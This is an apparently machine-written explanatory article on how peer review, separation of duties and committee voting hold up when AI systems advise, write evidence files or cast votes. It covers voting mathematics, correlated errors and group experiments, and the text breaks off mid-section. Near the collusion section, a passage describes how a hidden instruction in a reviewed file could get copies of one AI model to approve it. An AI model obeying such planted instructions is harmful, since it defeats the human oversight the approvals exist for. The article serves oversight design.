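# Peer review, separation of duties and committee voting as safeguards on high-consequence AI-assisted decisions

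## What peer review, separated duties and committee votes are, and where AI enters

Peer review, separation of duties and committee voting prevent one person in an organisation from making a serious decision alone. A second engineer checks a bridge design, a bank bars the clerk who enters a payment from also releasing it, and a company board votes before selling a subsidiary. These safeguards rely on each approver making a separate judgment. That is less certain when the approvers have all read the same AI analysis, or when one of them is an AI, because the second approval may then only repeat the first.

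### What each safeguard protects against

In peer review, a person examines a piece of work or a proposed decision produced by someone else of similar competence. The purpose is to catch honest mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or an overlooked test result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, distinguishes two ways of arranging a second check. In sequence, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel, both assess the case at the same time, without knowing each other's view. Only the parallel arrangement secures independent judgment, meaning that each reviewer records a judgment before seeing the opinion of any other reviewer, human or AI.

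Separation of duties divides a task so that no person or system can complete it alone, for example by splitting proposing, approving and executing. It targets fraud and unilateral action. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the usual example of an employee who both creates and approves purchase orders, and so can write a phony one and pocket the money. If two people must act, the fraud requires a conspiracy, which is riskier. The second person need not know more about purchasing than the first, because the protection comes from the need to corrupt both.

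The simplest version is dual authorization, also called the two-person rule or the four-eyes principle, which requires two authorised parties to approve an action. In its catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder (text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*).

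In a committee vote, at least k of the n members must approve an action before it may go ahead. Voting addresses the limits of one person's judgment on questions where honest and competent people can disagree. The EDPS, drawing on a proposal by the scholar Laux, lists collective decision-making as a way to reduce individual bias, but adds that including more people does not guarantee a more competent decision.

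A safeguard against one of these threats may be useless against another. Two missile officers who must turn their keys together protect the public from a rogue officer, but not from a mistaken order, because judging the order is not their job. Similarly, even an excellent peer reviewer may not detect that an author has invented the data. Any safeguard can also fail in two ways: it can let through an action that should not go ahead (a false approval) or stop one that should (a false rejection). Raising a voting threshold generally reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, by amounts that depend on the mathematics of voting.

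### Origins in computer security

The practice is far older than computers, but its exact definitions come largely from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. They credited Roger Needham with making this observation in 1973, and cited bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as existing uses.

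The Clark–Wilson model of 1987, a set of rules for keeping commercial data trustworthy, gave separation of duties another purpose, checking that records match the world, which bears directly on AI. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, explains that a computer can check whether its records agree with one another but normally has no sensors to check them against the world. Clark and Wilson therefore split an operation into parts and required a different person for each. In their purchasing example, the parts are ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and authorising payment. The person confirming the delivery can look at the goods, which nobody at a desk can do. If that person just copies the quantities from the invoice, the form still has several names on it, but nobody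 has checked it against the goods.

Li and colleagues state the general rule that a separation policy requires at least k different users to complete a sensitive task of n steps, with k no larger than n. Organisations can enforce this rule through static separation, which bars anyone from ever holding certain roles together, or dynamic separation, which lets a person hold those roles but not use more than one of them on the same transaction.

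Nash and Poland illustrate the difference in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) with an office where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Under static separation, a supervisor could never verify an invoice, even a complicated one that needs a supervisor's experience. Nash and Poland observed that supervisors in real offices do verify invoices, but never authorise payment on an invoice they have verified. Simon and Zurko likewise judged the static form too rigid for most human organisations.

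Static separation also has a loophole. Li and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who orders goods, then loses permission to order and gains permission to pay. Bob never holds both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. Dynamic separation closes this loophole because the system keeps a history of who did what to each item.

Both forms depend on the approvers actually being different. Simon and Zurko note that an organisation must separate duties between people, not just between accounts, since one person may have several. Nash and Poland warn that if the rules stop an office from working over a lunch break, staff will break them, for instance by "borrowing" passwords. The log then shows two approvals even though only one person has reviewed the decision. Two AI agents with separate accounts but the same underlying model raise the same problem in a form that the designers of these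 rules had no reason to consider.

### Power to refuse, power to start, power to stop

The value of a committee's judgment depends on whether its refusal stops the action or is only advice that someone else can overrule. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but, as the EDPS points out, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Even with better judgment, the group could not have prevented a false approval on its own.

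The power to start an action also differs from the power to stop it. American land-based nuclear missiles are an example. At the former launch centre Delta One, according to the National Park Service, the launch switches stood 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both keys. Turning the keys together produced only one launch vote, and a launch takes two votes from two separate crews, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*. The Air Force also treats blocking an authorised launch as a grave failure, so it gives no single crew a veto. If one launch centre tries to inhibit an authorised launch, several others can override it.

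An organisation that is mainly worried about false approvals can require many approvals to proceed and let any one member halt the action. The NIST text on dual authorization offers a practical argument for this asymmetry. It tells organisations to weigh the risk of a two-person rule where safety demands an immediate response. An emergency stop that needs a second signature may come too late. An irreversible action, though, can be stopped only before it is executed. If a panel approves on Monday an action planned for Friday, any member can still halt it during those four days, but if execution immediately follows the vote, the panel has only the approval threshold to prevent a mistake. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an EDPS checklist, advises organisations to make pause rights explicit and to decide who may pause a system and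 how quickly.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system deny access by default and allow it only when a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block legitimate access, and people soon complain, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed. By the same reasoning, if a panel counts silence as consent, its mistaken approvals will tend to go unnoticed.

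### One decision, six places for an AI

An AI can take part in such a process as an adviser before the vote, a separate reader, a challenger that argues the opposing side, the author of the evidence file, the proposer of the action, or an approver whose decision counts. A hypothetical case shows what difference the AI's role makes.

Suppose a health agency can release mosquitoes with an engineered gene that spreads through the wild population and makes it collapse. The agency cannot recall the insects once it releases them. A panel of an ecologist, a physician and a geneticist decides, and two votes are enough to proceed. An AI system has analysed the field surveys and recommends release, but it has missed a harmless related species that can interbreed with the target. An old survey lists that species under an outdated name, which the ecologist would recognise.

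When the AI acts as an adviser, the three members see its recommendation before they decide. The ecologist can still open the old survey but now has less reason to. If all three accept the analysis, they make a shared error, a mistake that several reviewers make because they rely on the same source, and the minutes record a unanimous vote. Following an AI recommendation when it is wrong is called overreliance. DLA Piper notes that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it, which may encourage overreliance. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. It also reports an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure does not show whether the officers had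 stopped using their own judgment, because attentive officers would produce the same figure if the tool were right 95% of the time.

The agency could instead use the AI as a separate reader. The members study the surveys and record their votes before the agency opens the AI's verdict and combines it with theirs. The ecologist has found the old name and votes no, while the physician, the geneticist and the AI favour release, so the flaw now shows up as a disagreement. Under a plain two-vote threshold, the release still goes ahead. If any disagreement triggers arbitration, in which one person or a panel makes a further decision on the disputed case, someone will ask the ecologist to explain the no vote. The drawback of separate reading is that the members can't use whatever the AI got right when they decide how to vote.

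When AI serves as a challenger, the agency asks a second system for the strongest case against release. If that system works from the original surveys, it may find the missing species. If it works from the first system's cleaned-up table, it will probably produce fluent objections about cost and public opinion but overlook the missing species. The members hear its arguments before they vote, so a challenger is a kind of adviser, and the members' judgments are still not independent of AI.

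AI's role is hardest to notice when it writes the evidence file. It makes no recommendation, but condenses thousands of pages of surveys into forty. The members read those pages, do not confer, and cast sealed votes, which in principle is the best form of the parallel arrangement. All three vote for release because the file omits the second species. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism", software designers should minimise whatever several users share and all depend on. Applied to the panel, the principle suggests that at least one member should work from the raw surveys. That is a small effort relative to what is at stake, though someone has to read thousands of pages.

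When the AI is the proposer, it chooses the island, the date and the number of insects and drafts the order. The panel then has to work out who counts as the author. If the geneticist gave the AI its task, the geneticist's vote is close to approving their own work. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, applies dynamic separation of duties to a person and the AI that works for them. Its AI assistant, Copilot, can write a change and submit it as a pull request, a proposal that others examine before it enters the shared code. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if Copilot requests a user's review, that user's approval will not count and another reviewer must approve.

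Finally, the AI can be a counted approver, with its own vote. If it takes the geneticist's seat, the threshold is still two of three, but one human vote is now enough because the AI is certain to support its own analysis. The agency therefore counts the AI's judgment twice, once as analysis and once as a vote, and the ecologist's objection fails if the physician agrees with the AI.

Organisations have begun to give AI this role. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators may let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a project requires. The option is off by default, and without it Copilot's assessment is only a comment. Administrators can also restrict which files Copilot may approve. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes its project-specific review instructions from the branch that contains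 the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it fits poorly with separation of duties because an author can edit Copilot's instructions in the same proposal that Copilot will review.

A more conspicuous example is SKAI, an AI system that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented in October 2025 as a voting member of its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) calls it a "digital independent member". Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that its vote extends to strategic, financial and governance matters. SKAI took part in its first board meeting that month, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). It analyses material that includes the board's own decisions since 2008, so it could be independent in the corporate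 sense, with no stake in the company, and still have learned its judgment from the board it is supposed to check. Fergana News reported that critics called the appointment a publicity stunt, and traced the idea back to 2014, when the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm named VITAL a vote on investments.

### Why the gravest decisions are hard to study

The mosquito release is a highest-consequence decision because it affects many people, nobody can undo it, and the agency will face few like it. Its scale and irreversibility are the reasons to want a second judgment, but because such decisions are rare, it is hard to find out whether the agency is getting one. If an organisation makes two such decisions a year and one proposal in twenty is bad, it sees a bad proposal about once a decade. By the usual statistical standards, it would need roughly twenty bad proposals, which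 would take two centuries, to distinguish a panel that catches half of them from one that catches four-fifths.

The EDPS notes that people who monitor a system that seldom fails become less vigilant over time, which also weakens the safeguard. Threat Image Projection, a partial remedy used in airport-style X-ray screening, inserts fictional threat items at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This works for tasks with a steady stream of similar cases. An agency could not easily convince its panel that a fictitious island was real, and planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

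Most of what researchers know therefore comes from similar situations. Mathematical theory can show what follows if reviewers err independently, but not whether they do. Controlled experiments can show that AI advice changes people's judgment, usually at low stakes. Clinical studies can count real errors, but in routine decisions. Measurements of AI reviewers can show how often models fail together on tasks with known answers. Workplace observation can show how people carry out a compulsory second check, though seldom what would have happened without it. Rules and company documents can show what an organisation requires or promises, but not what it does. Case reports can show that a safeguard failed, but not how often it worked.

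## Theory: voting thresholds, shared errors and incentives

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than one person. His jury theorem supports the common belief that more approvals make a decision safer, but only if people make their mistakes independently. Later theorists studied what happens when members make the same mistakes, and when they have reasons to vote against their own judgment or to stop checking.

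### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct regardless of how the group votes. It assumes that each member has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one is right tells us nothing about the others. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. It approaches certainty because the share of correct votes settles near p, which is above one half, as the group grows.

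Suppose three reviewers each independently approve 10% of bad proposals and reject 10% of good ones. The majority errs if exactly two reviewers err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. With five reviewers, the majority errs 0.9% of the time, and with seven, 0.3%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each reviewer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes errors more likely. Voting can also reduce accuracy when reviewers differ in competence. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, which is right 79% of the time. A group's average competence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an example based on a 1956 theorem by Hoeffding.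 Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time can still reach a wrong verdict by majority vote, but two infallible jurors and a third who is right only 10% of the time have the same average and never do. Under a unanimity rule, that third juror would block nearly every correct decision.

An even-sized panel, such as one person and one AI, also needs a rule for breaking ties, which experimenters have studied separately.

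### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A majority is only one possible threshold. Suppose at least k of n reviewers must approve, and each approves a given proposal with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the proposal passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For a bad proposal in the example, p is 0.1 and the formula gives the rate of false approvals. For a good one, p is 0.9, and the rate of false rejections is one minus the result.

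Requiring two approvals out of three gives a false approval rate and a false rejection rate of 2.8% each. Requiring all three cuts false approvals to 0.1%, because every reviewer would have to approve a bad proposal by mistake, but raises false rejections to 27.1%, because one mistaken objection can stop a good proposal. If only one approval is required, the false approval rate is 27.1% and the false rejection rate is 0.1%.

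In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a theory of organisations on this trade-off. They compared a "hierarchy", where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a "polyarchy", where any one unit may approve it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so it does relatively well when most projects are good. An organisation can become a polyarchy by accident if a rule asks for one signature and a proposer may try one reviewer after another until somebody signs. Ten reviewers of the quality in the example would then let through 65% of bad proposals.

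*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) points out that a hierarchy also saves work. In a committee, all three members examine every proposal. In a three-level hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved, and the third only what the second has approved, so a bad proposal takes 1.11 reviews on average and a good one 2.71. However, reviewing in sequence takes longer. The calculation also assumes that reviewers at every level have the same error rate, which is doubtful when the last reviewer knows that two colleagues have already approved the proposal.

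### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how common bad proposals are. Sah and Stiglitz combine the two in a single ratio:

β = (share of bad proposals × loss from approving one) ÷ (share of good proposals × loss from rejecting one).

In the three-reviewer example, requiring three approvals instead of two lowers false approvals by 2.7 percentage points (from 2.8% to 0.1%) and raises false rejections by 24.3 points. The stricter rule is worth it only if β is greater than 24.3 ÷ 2.7 = 9. By the same reasoning, one approval is enough if β is below 1/9. If β is above 729, even three approvals are not enough, so the organisation should refuse all such proposals or find more reviewers.

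If half of all proposals are bad, unanimity is therefore the best of these rules once a false approval does more than 9 times as much harm as a false rejection. If one in ten is bad, a false approval must do more than 81 times as much harm, and if one in a hundred is bad, more than 891 times. Among 10,000 proposals of which 100 are bad, unanimity stops about 3 more bad proposals than majority voting does, but also about 2,400 more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that a committee should require more approvals the worse the proposals that reach it.

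Unanimity can still be justified for grave decisions when bad proposals are rare. Wrongly releasing the engineered mosquitoes is permanent, while wrongly refusing the release may only delay it by a season if the agency can resubmit the plan with better surveys. The loss ratio could easily exceed 891. But some refusals are irreversible too, for example when a hospital committee turns down an emergency treatment and the patient dies.

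More accurate reviewers make unanimity less necessary. If each reviewer in the example erred 5% of the time, unanimity would be justified only if β exceeded 19. Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as reviewers improve, when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely.

Adding reviewers can also reduce both false approvals and false rejections. If four of five reviewers must approve, false approvals fall to 0.05% and false rejections to 8.1%, both lower than when three of three must approve. One mistaken objection no longer blocks approval, and approval takes four votes instead of three. Sah (1991) compares this with Moore and Shannon's engineering theorem that a completely reliable system can be built from enough unreliable parts. Sah notes that the theorem requires an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite cost. The theorem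 also requires that the parts do not all fail for the same reason.

### When reviewers share a mistake

Suppose that all three reviewers read the same AI-written brief on each proposal before they vote. The brief is wrong for 5% of bad proposals, which it labels "safe", and each reviewer approves these with probability 0.8. To isolate the effect of sharing, we hold each reviewer's overall error on bad proposals at 10%. Each reviewer then wrongly approves 6.3% of the other bad proposals, since 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 = 0.10. Testing the reviewers one at a time would show the same accuracy as before.

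Together they are much less safe. Under unanimity, false approvals rise from 0.1% to about 2.6%:

0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 0.026.

The brief was wrong for about 99% of the bad proposals that pass unanimously. Under majority voting, false approvals rise from 2.8% to about 5.6%.

Extra reviewers add less protection when they share errors. With independent errors, one reviewer lets through 10% of bad proposals, two let through 1%, and three let through 0.1%. With the shared brief, a second reviewer reduces the rate only to 3.6% and a third to 2.6%, because the third approves 72% of the bad proposals that the first two approved.

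The table compares several rules, on the assumption that the brief leaves the reviewers' errors on good proposals independent.

| Approvals required | False approvals, independent errors | False approvals, shared brief | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 21.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 27.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.3% |

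Requiring approval from four of five reviewers is no longer clearly better than requiring it from all three of three. The four-of-five rule still rejects fewer good proposals, but it now approves more bad ones, because four of five reviewers can easily approve a bad proposal when all five have read the same mistaken brief.

Adding members to a panel that decides by majority cannot bring false approvals below about 5%. The rate is 4.9% with seven members and gradually rises back to 5% in larger panels, because the more members there are, the more likely it is that most of them will follow a wrong brief. Requiring unanimity slowly lowers the rate, since each new member has a 20% chance of not following a wrong brief. But with ten members, 0.5% of bad proposals still pass, and the panel rejects 65% of good ones.

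A better brief doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the AI is so helpful that reviewers never approve a bad proposal unless the brief is wrong about it. Each reviewer then approves 4% of bad proposals, down from 10% without a brief. But a majority vote of three reviewers approves 4.5%, up from 2.8%. An organisation that judges an AI tool by how much it helps each reviewer would miss that the panel's decisions had got worse.

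Secret ballots do not prevent shared errors either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent whenever voters don't influence one another. Shared evidence, shared methods or even a hot, noisy room can make voters right or wrong together. Adding voters can average out their separate misreadings of the evidence but cannot correct the evidence itself, so in the limit, according to the encyclopedia, a group is as good as the facts it has to work with. In the example, the brief misleads the reviewers on 5% of bad proposals, so even a very large committee voting by majority can catch at most 95% of them.

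Giving one member a different source is more effective. Suppose two reviewers read the brief and the third works from the original records, still with a 10% error rate. Under unanimity, false approvals fall from 2.6% to 0.36%. Under majority voting, they fall only from 5.6% to 4.9%, because the two who read the brief can outvote the third, as with the ecologist on the mosquito panel. The organisation gets most of the benefit of an independent reviewer only if that person's objection can stop the action or send it to arbitration.

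### How much a correlated vote is worth

A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes,

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the shared-brief example, ρ is about 0.29 on bad proposals, so three reviewers count as about 1.9, and even a huge panel counts as no more than 3.5.

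The formula gives the exact spread of the average vote if all members are equally variable and every pair is equally correlated. It reasonably approximates how often a majority errs only when the panel is large and the correlation comes from many small influences, so that the share of approvals follows roughly a bell curve. The approximation is poor when one rare mistake misleads everybody. With 3.5 effective votes, the very large panel in the example should let through between 0.9% and 2.8% of bad proposals, the rates for majority votes of five and three independent reviewers, but it lets through 5%. The formula therefore underestimates the risk from rare shared mistakes, which matter most in high-consequence decisions.

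A single correlation figure is not enough to determine how accurate a group's decisions will be. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, for members of equal competence, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy under one way of modelling the dependence, and that adding members to such a jury can reduce its accuracy until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more improves it. But the same paper describes a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on accuracy. To predict how well its reviewers will perform as a group, an organisation would need to know how often three or more of them err on the same case, as well as how often pairs do, and most organisations could never measure this.

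Theorists of correlated votes have mainly looked for conditions under which Condorcet's optimism about majorities holds. Krishna Ladha proved a version of the jury theorem for dependent jurors in 1992. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) describes results of this type as setting an upper limit on correlation, below which a majority still does better than an individual. The shared-brief panel meets that modest standard, since it falsely approves 5.6% of the time and a single reviewer does so 10% of the time. But the panel still makes twice as many false approvals as its designers would expect if they assumed that reviewers' errors were independent.

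Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) showed that a very large group using a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer when its members' votes are significantly correlated, as long as the average covariance between voters (how far their errors move together) becomes small as the group grows. That is plausible in a large electorate, where people may share errors with family and friends but share few with most other voters. A panel whose members all read the same brief doesn't meet the condition, because each new member is as likely to share the others' errors as the existing members are.

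Another line of work models an opinion leader whom each member copies with some probability. An AI adviser fits this description. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) analyses approval voting, where members may approve as many options as they like, and shows that a large group is sure to choose the right option if the leader's influence π stays below Δp ÷ (Δp + 1). Δp is the gap between a member's chance of approving the right option and the chance of approving a wrong one. For members with the error rates in the example, Δp is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the limit is about 44%. If members copy the AI less often than that, a large enough panel will outvote it when it is wrong. If they copy it more often, adding members makes the AI's mistake more likely to prevail. The reviewers in the example behave as if they copied the brief almost 80% of the time. The paper also finds that no single correlation limit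 works for every group when members differ in competence, so it offers a cautious bound based on the most strongly correlated pair.

### Why a reviewer may hide a doubt

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that when a verdict must be unanimous, even well-meaning jurors have a reason to vote against what they believe.

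If a reviewer on the original panel of three, working without the AI brief, finds something worrying, their vote under unanimity changes the outcome only if the other two approve, because otherwise the proposal fails anyway. A strategic reviewer therefore decides as if both colleagues, each right nine times in ten, have judged the proposal safe. If good and bad proposals are equally common, two approvals against one doubt make the odds 9 to 1 that this proposal is good. A reviewer who thinks approving a bad proposal is as bad as rejecting a good one should then approve it despite the doubt.

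If every reviewer always reasoned this way, approvals would contain no information, and reviewers would have no reason to defer to them. In the stable outcome, reviewers suppress their doubts only some of the time, about 23% in the example. Unanimity then produces 2.9% false approvals and 21.3% false rejections, both worse than under an honest majority vote. With twelve reviewers, each suppresses a doubt about 78% of the time, and false approvals rise to 7.0%. This illustrates the claim in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's paper that, under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may increase with the size of the jury.

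This result reverses if a false approval is more than nine times as harmful as a false rejection, in which case the doubtful reviewer in the three-person panel should object. If half of all proposals are bad, unanimity also becomes the right threshold at that ratio. So in this model, reviewers are tempted to hide doubts when an organisation demands unanimity for decisions that do not warrant it. This is less of a problem for a panel whose main concern is avoiding false approvals.

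The model also leaves out two features of real juries, mistrials and communication, which Coughlan (2000) added in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. If a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, a lone objector need not fear setting a guilty person free for good. Coughlan found that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium (nobody gains by departing from it alone) under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then minimises error better than any other rule. A panel resembles Coughlan's jury if it sends split votes to arbitration, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's if it treats every split as a final refusal.

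Discussion before the vote matters because members can tell each other what they have found instead of having to infer it by imagining a tied vote. Gerardi and Yariv proved in *Deliberative voting* (2007) that once jurors can talk freely, all voting rules other than unanimity make the same set of outcomes possible in equilibrium. This does not establish that jurors will talk honestly. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, concluded that unanimity can support full disclosure only under the demanding condition that, in effect, everyone knows all members want the same thing. A member with a veto who privately favours refusal has little reason to mention evidence for going ahead. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some had thought.

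Laboratory experiments partly support both sides. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli and colleagues gave groups of three or six people private clues about which of two states was true, and varied the voting rule and whether the groups could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people whose own clue pointed to innocence still voted to "convict", roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But contrary to the theory, groups wrongly "convicted" less often under unanimity than under majority rule, because enough people still voted honestly.

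Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different results, as the theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced the differences and made decisions more efficient under every rule. The experimenters designed the clues in these artificial tasks to be informative, so the results show how well people can pool good evidence, but not whether a panel would discover that its evidence is bad.

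This finding is in tension with the case for independent judgment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, discussion makes members' votes more alike but usually makes each member better informed. The gain is largest when members start with different sources, and a panel whose members have all read the same AI brief has little to exchange. An organisation can keep much of both benefits by asking members to write down a judgment before they meet, then letting them argue and vote. It can also analyse the written judgments later to see who had doubts before the discussion, which a unanimous vote afterwards would not show.

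### Why more checkers may each check less

Even a reviewer who votes honestly has to decide how carefully to check each proposal. A sole reviewer of the quality in the example stops 90% of bad proposals. On a panel of three where all must approve, each reviewer's care affects the outcome only when the other two have both missed the problem, which happens for 1% of bad proposals if they err independently. Careful review takes the same effort on a panel but seems to matter far less. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group.

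In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards might mean less security, for three reasons. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. An organisation may overcompensate, taking bigger risks because it feels better protected. And extra guards may introduce a common-mode error, a single failure that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a traitor among the guards. If one guard in 1,000 is a traitor, a force of 10 has a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance.

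The amount of shirking that cancels the benefit of a panel depends on the voting threshold. If two of three members must approve, the panel is no better than one careful reviewer once each member's error rate has risen from 10% to about 20%. If all three must approve, each member could let through as many as 46% of bad proposals before the panel became worse at stopping them than one careful reviewer. Unanimity can therefore tolerate a lot of laziness, as long as lazy reviewers still make independent mistakes. But the easiest way to save effort on a long evidence file is to read the AI's summary of it. Reviewers who do that become less careful and more likely to make the same mistakes, and the shared mistakes may do more damage than the loss of care.

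*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) examined Sagan's argument by simulating a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of his three mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking, but overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show only that these mechanisms are consistent with its assumptions about how guards behave.

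In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn cited some evidence, from interviews with guards and other sources, that the expansion of guard forces after 2001 had harmful side effects at some US nuclear plants, including guards feeling less like valued members of a team. Bunn nevertheless concluded that arguments like Sagan's show that the number of guards needs careful thought, but do not show that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. Similarly, a third approver may well be worth adding, but an organisation should check that the first two are still reading the file.

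### How collusion defeats separated duties

Everything above assumes that members want the right outcome, even if they are lazy or mistaken about it. Separation of duties is meant for cases where they do not, and it protects less well when a corrupt employee can recruit an honest one. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of being willing to commit fraud. If two particular people must both approve a payment, and their willingness is independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01%. But if a corrupt employee tries to recruit the other and succeeds one time in five, the chance that the pair will collude rises to about 0.4%, forty times as much.

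Unlike a shared error, collusion is deliberate, and the parties can time it for when they stand to gain most. An organisation may therefore see two approvers genuinely disagree for years and still learn little about whether they would cooperate in a fraud. Rotating duties, as NIST suggests, helps because a conspirator can't count on having the same partner next time.

The risk of collusion also grows with the number of people authorised to approve a decision. If any two of three authorised people can release a payment, there are three pairs who could conspire. If any two of ten can do it, there are 45. A similar effect appears without collusion in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where a larger committee with an unchanged threshold is more likely to accept a bad project. Organisations often widen the pool so that somebody is always available to sign, but each added person makes it easier for an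 author to find a willing approver. Assigning the reviewer at random removes much of the advantage an author gains from a larger pool.

A higher threshold makes fraud harder but obstruction easier. In a panel of n members where k must approve, k dishonest members can push an action through, while n − k + 1 can block it. If two of three members must approve, either takes two people. If all three must approve, fraud requires all three, but one dishonest or blackmailed member can block any action. That risk may be acceptable for an irreversible action that can wait, but it may not be for an urgent defensive measure, which is why no single missile crew has a veto.

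Requiring several approvals may protect less when the approvers are AIs, because an attacker may not need to compromise them one by one. If three approvals come from copies of the same model reading the same file, a hidden instruction in the file that gets one copy to approve will probably work on the others. Different models may offer more protection, depending on how often they fail together, which researchers have begun to measure. An attacker who controls the file and can test it privately against the same model can also revise it after each failure and try again, whereas a failed attempt to bribe a human colleague may be reported to the police.

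## Experiments: panels and second opinions with AI advice

The shared-brief example assumed that reviewers approve 80% of the bad proposals that an AI wrongly labels safe. Experiments can show how often real people follow wrong advice and whether colleagues talk them out of it. Most experimenters have used the AI as an adviser, but some have calculated what would happen if people and an AI judged the same cases separately.

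### How groups respond to AI advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with small groups at predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants read a short profile of a real defendant from Florida, covering age, race, previous crimes and the current charge. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to assess defendants. Ninety-three people decided alone. Another 233 formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in an online chat until every member chose the same answer. The researchers aimed for groups of three, but 43 groups had only two members because someone dropped out or stopped responding.

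Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the correct final decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |

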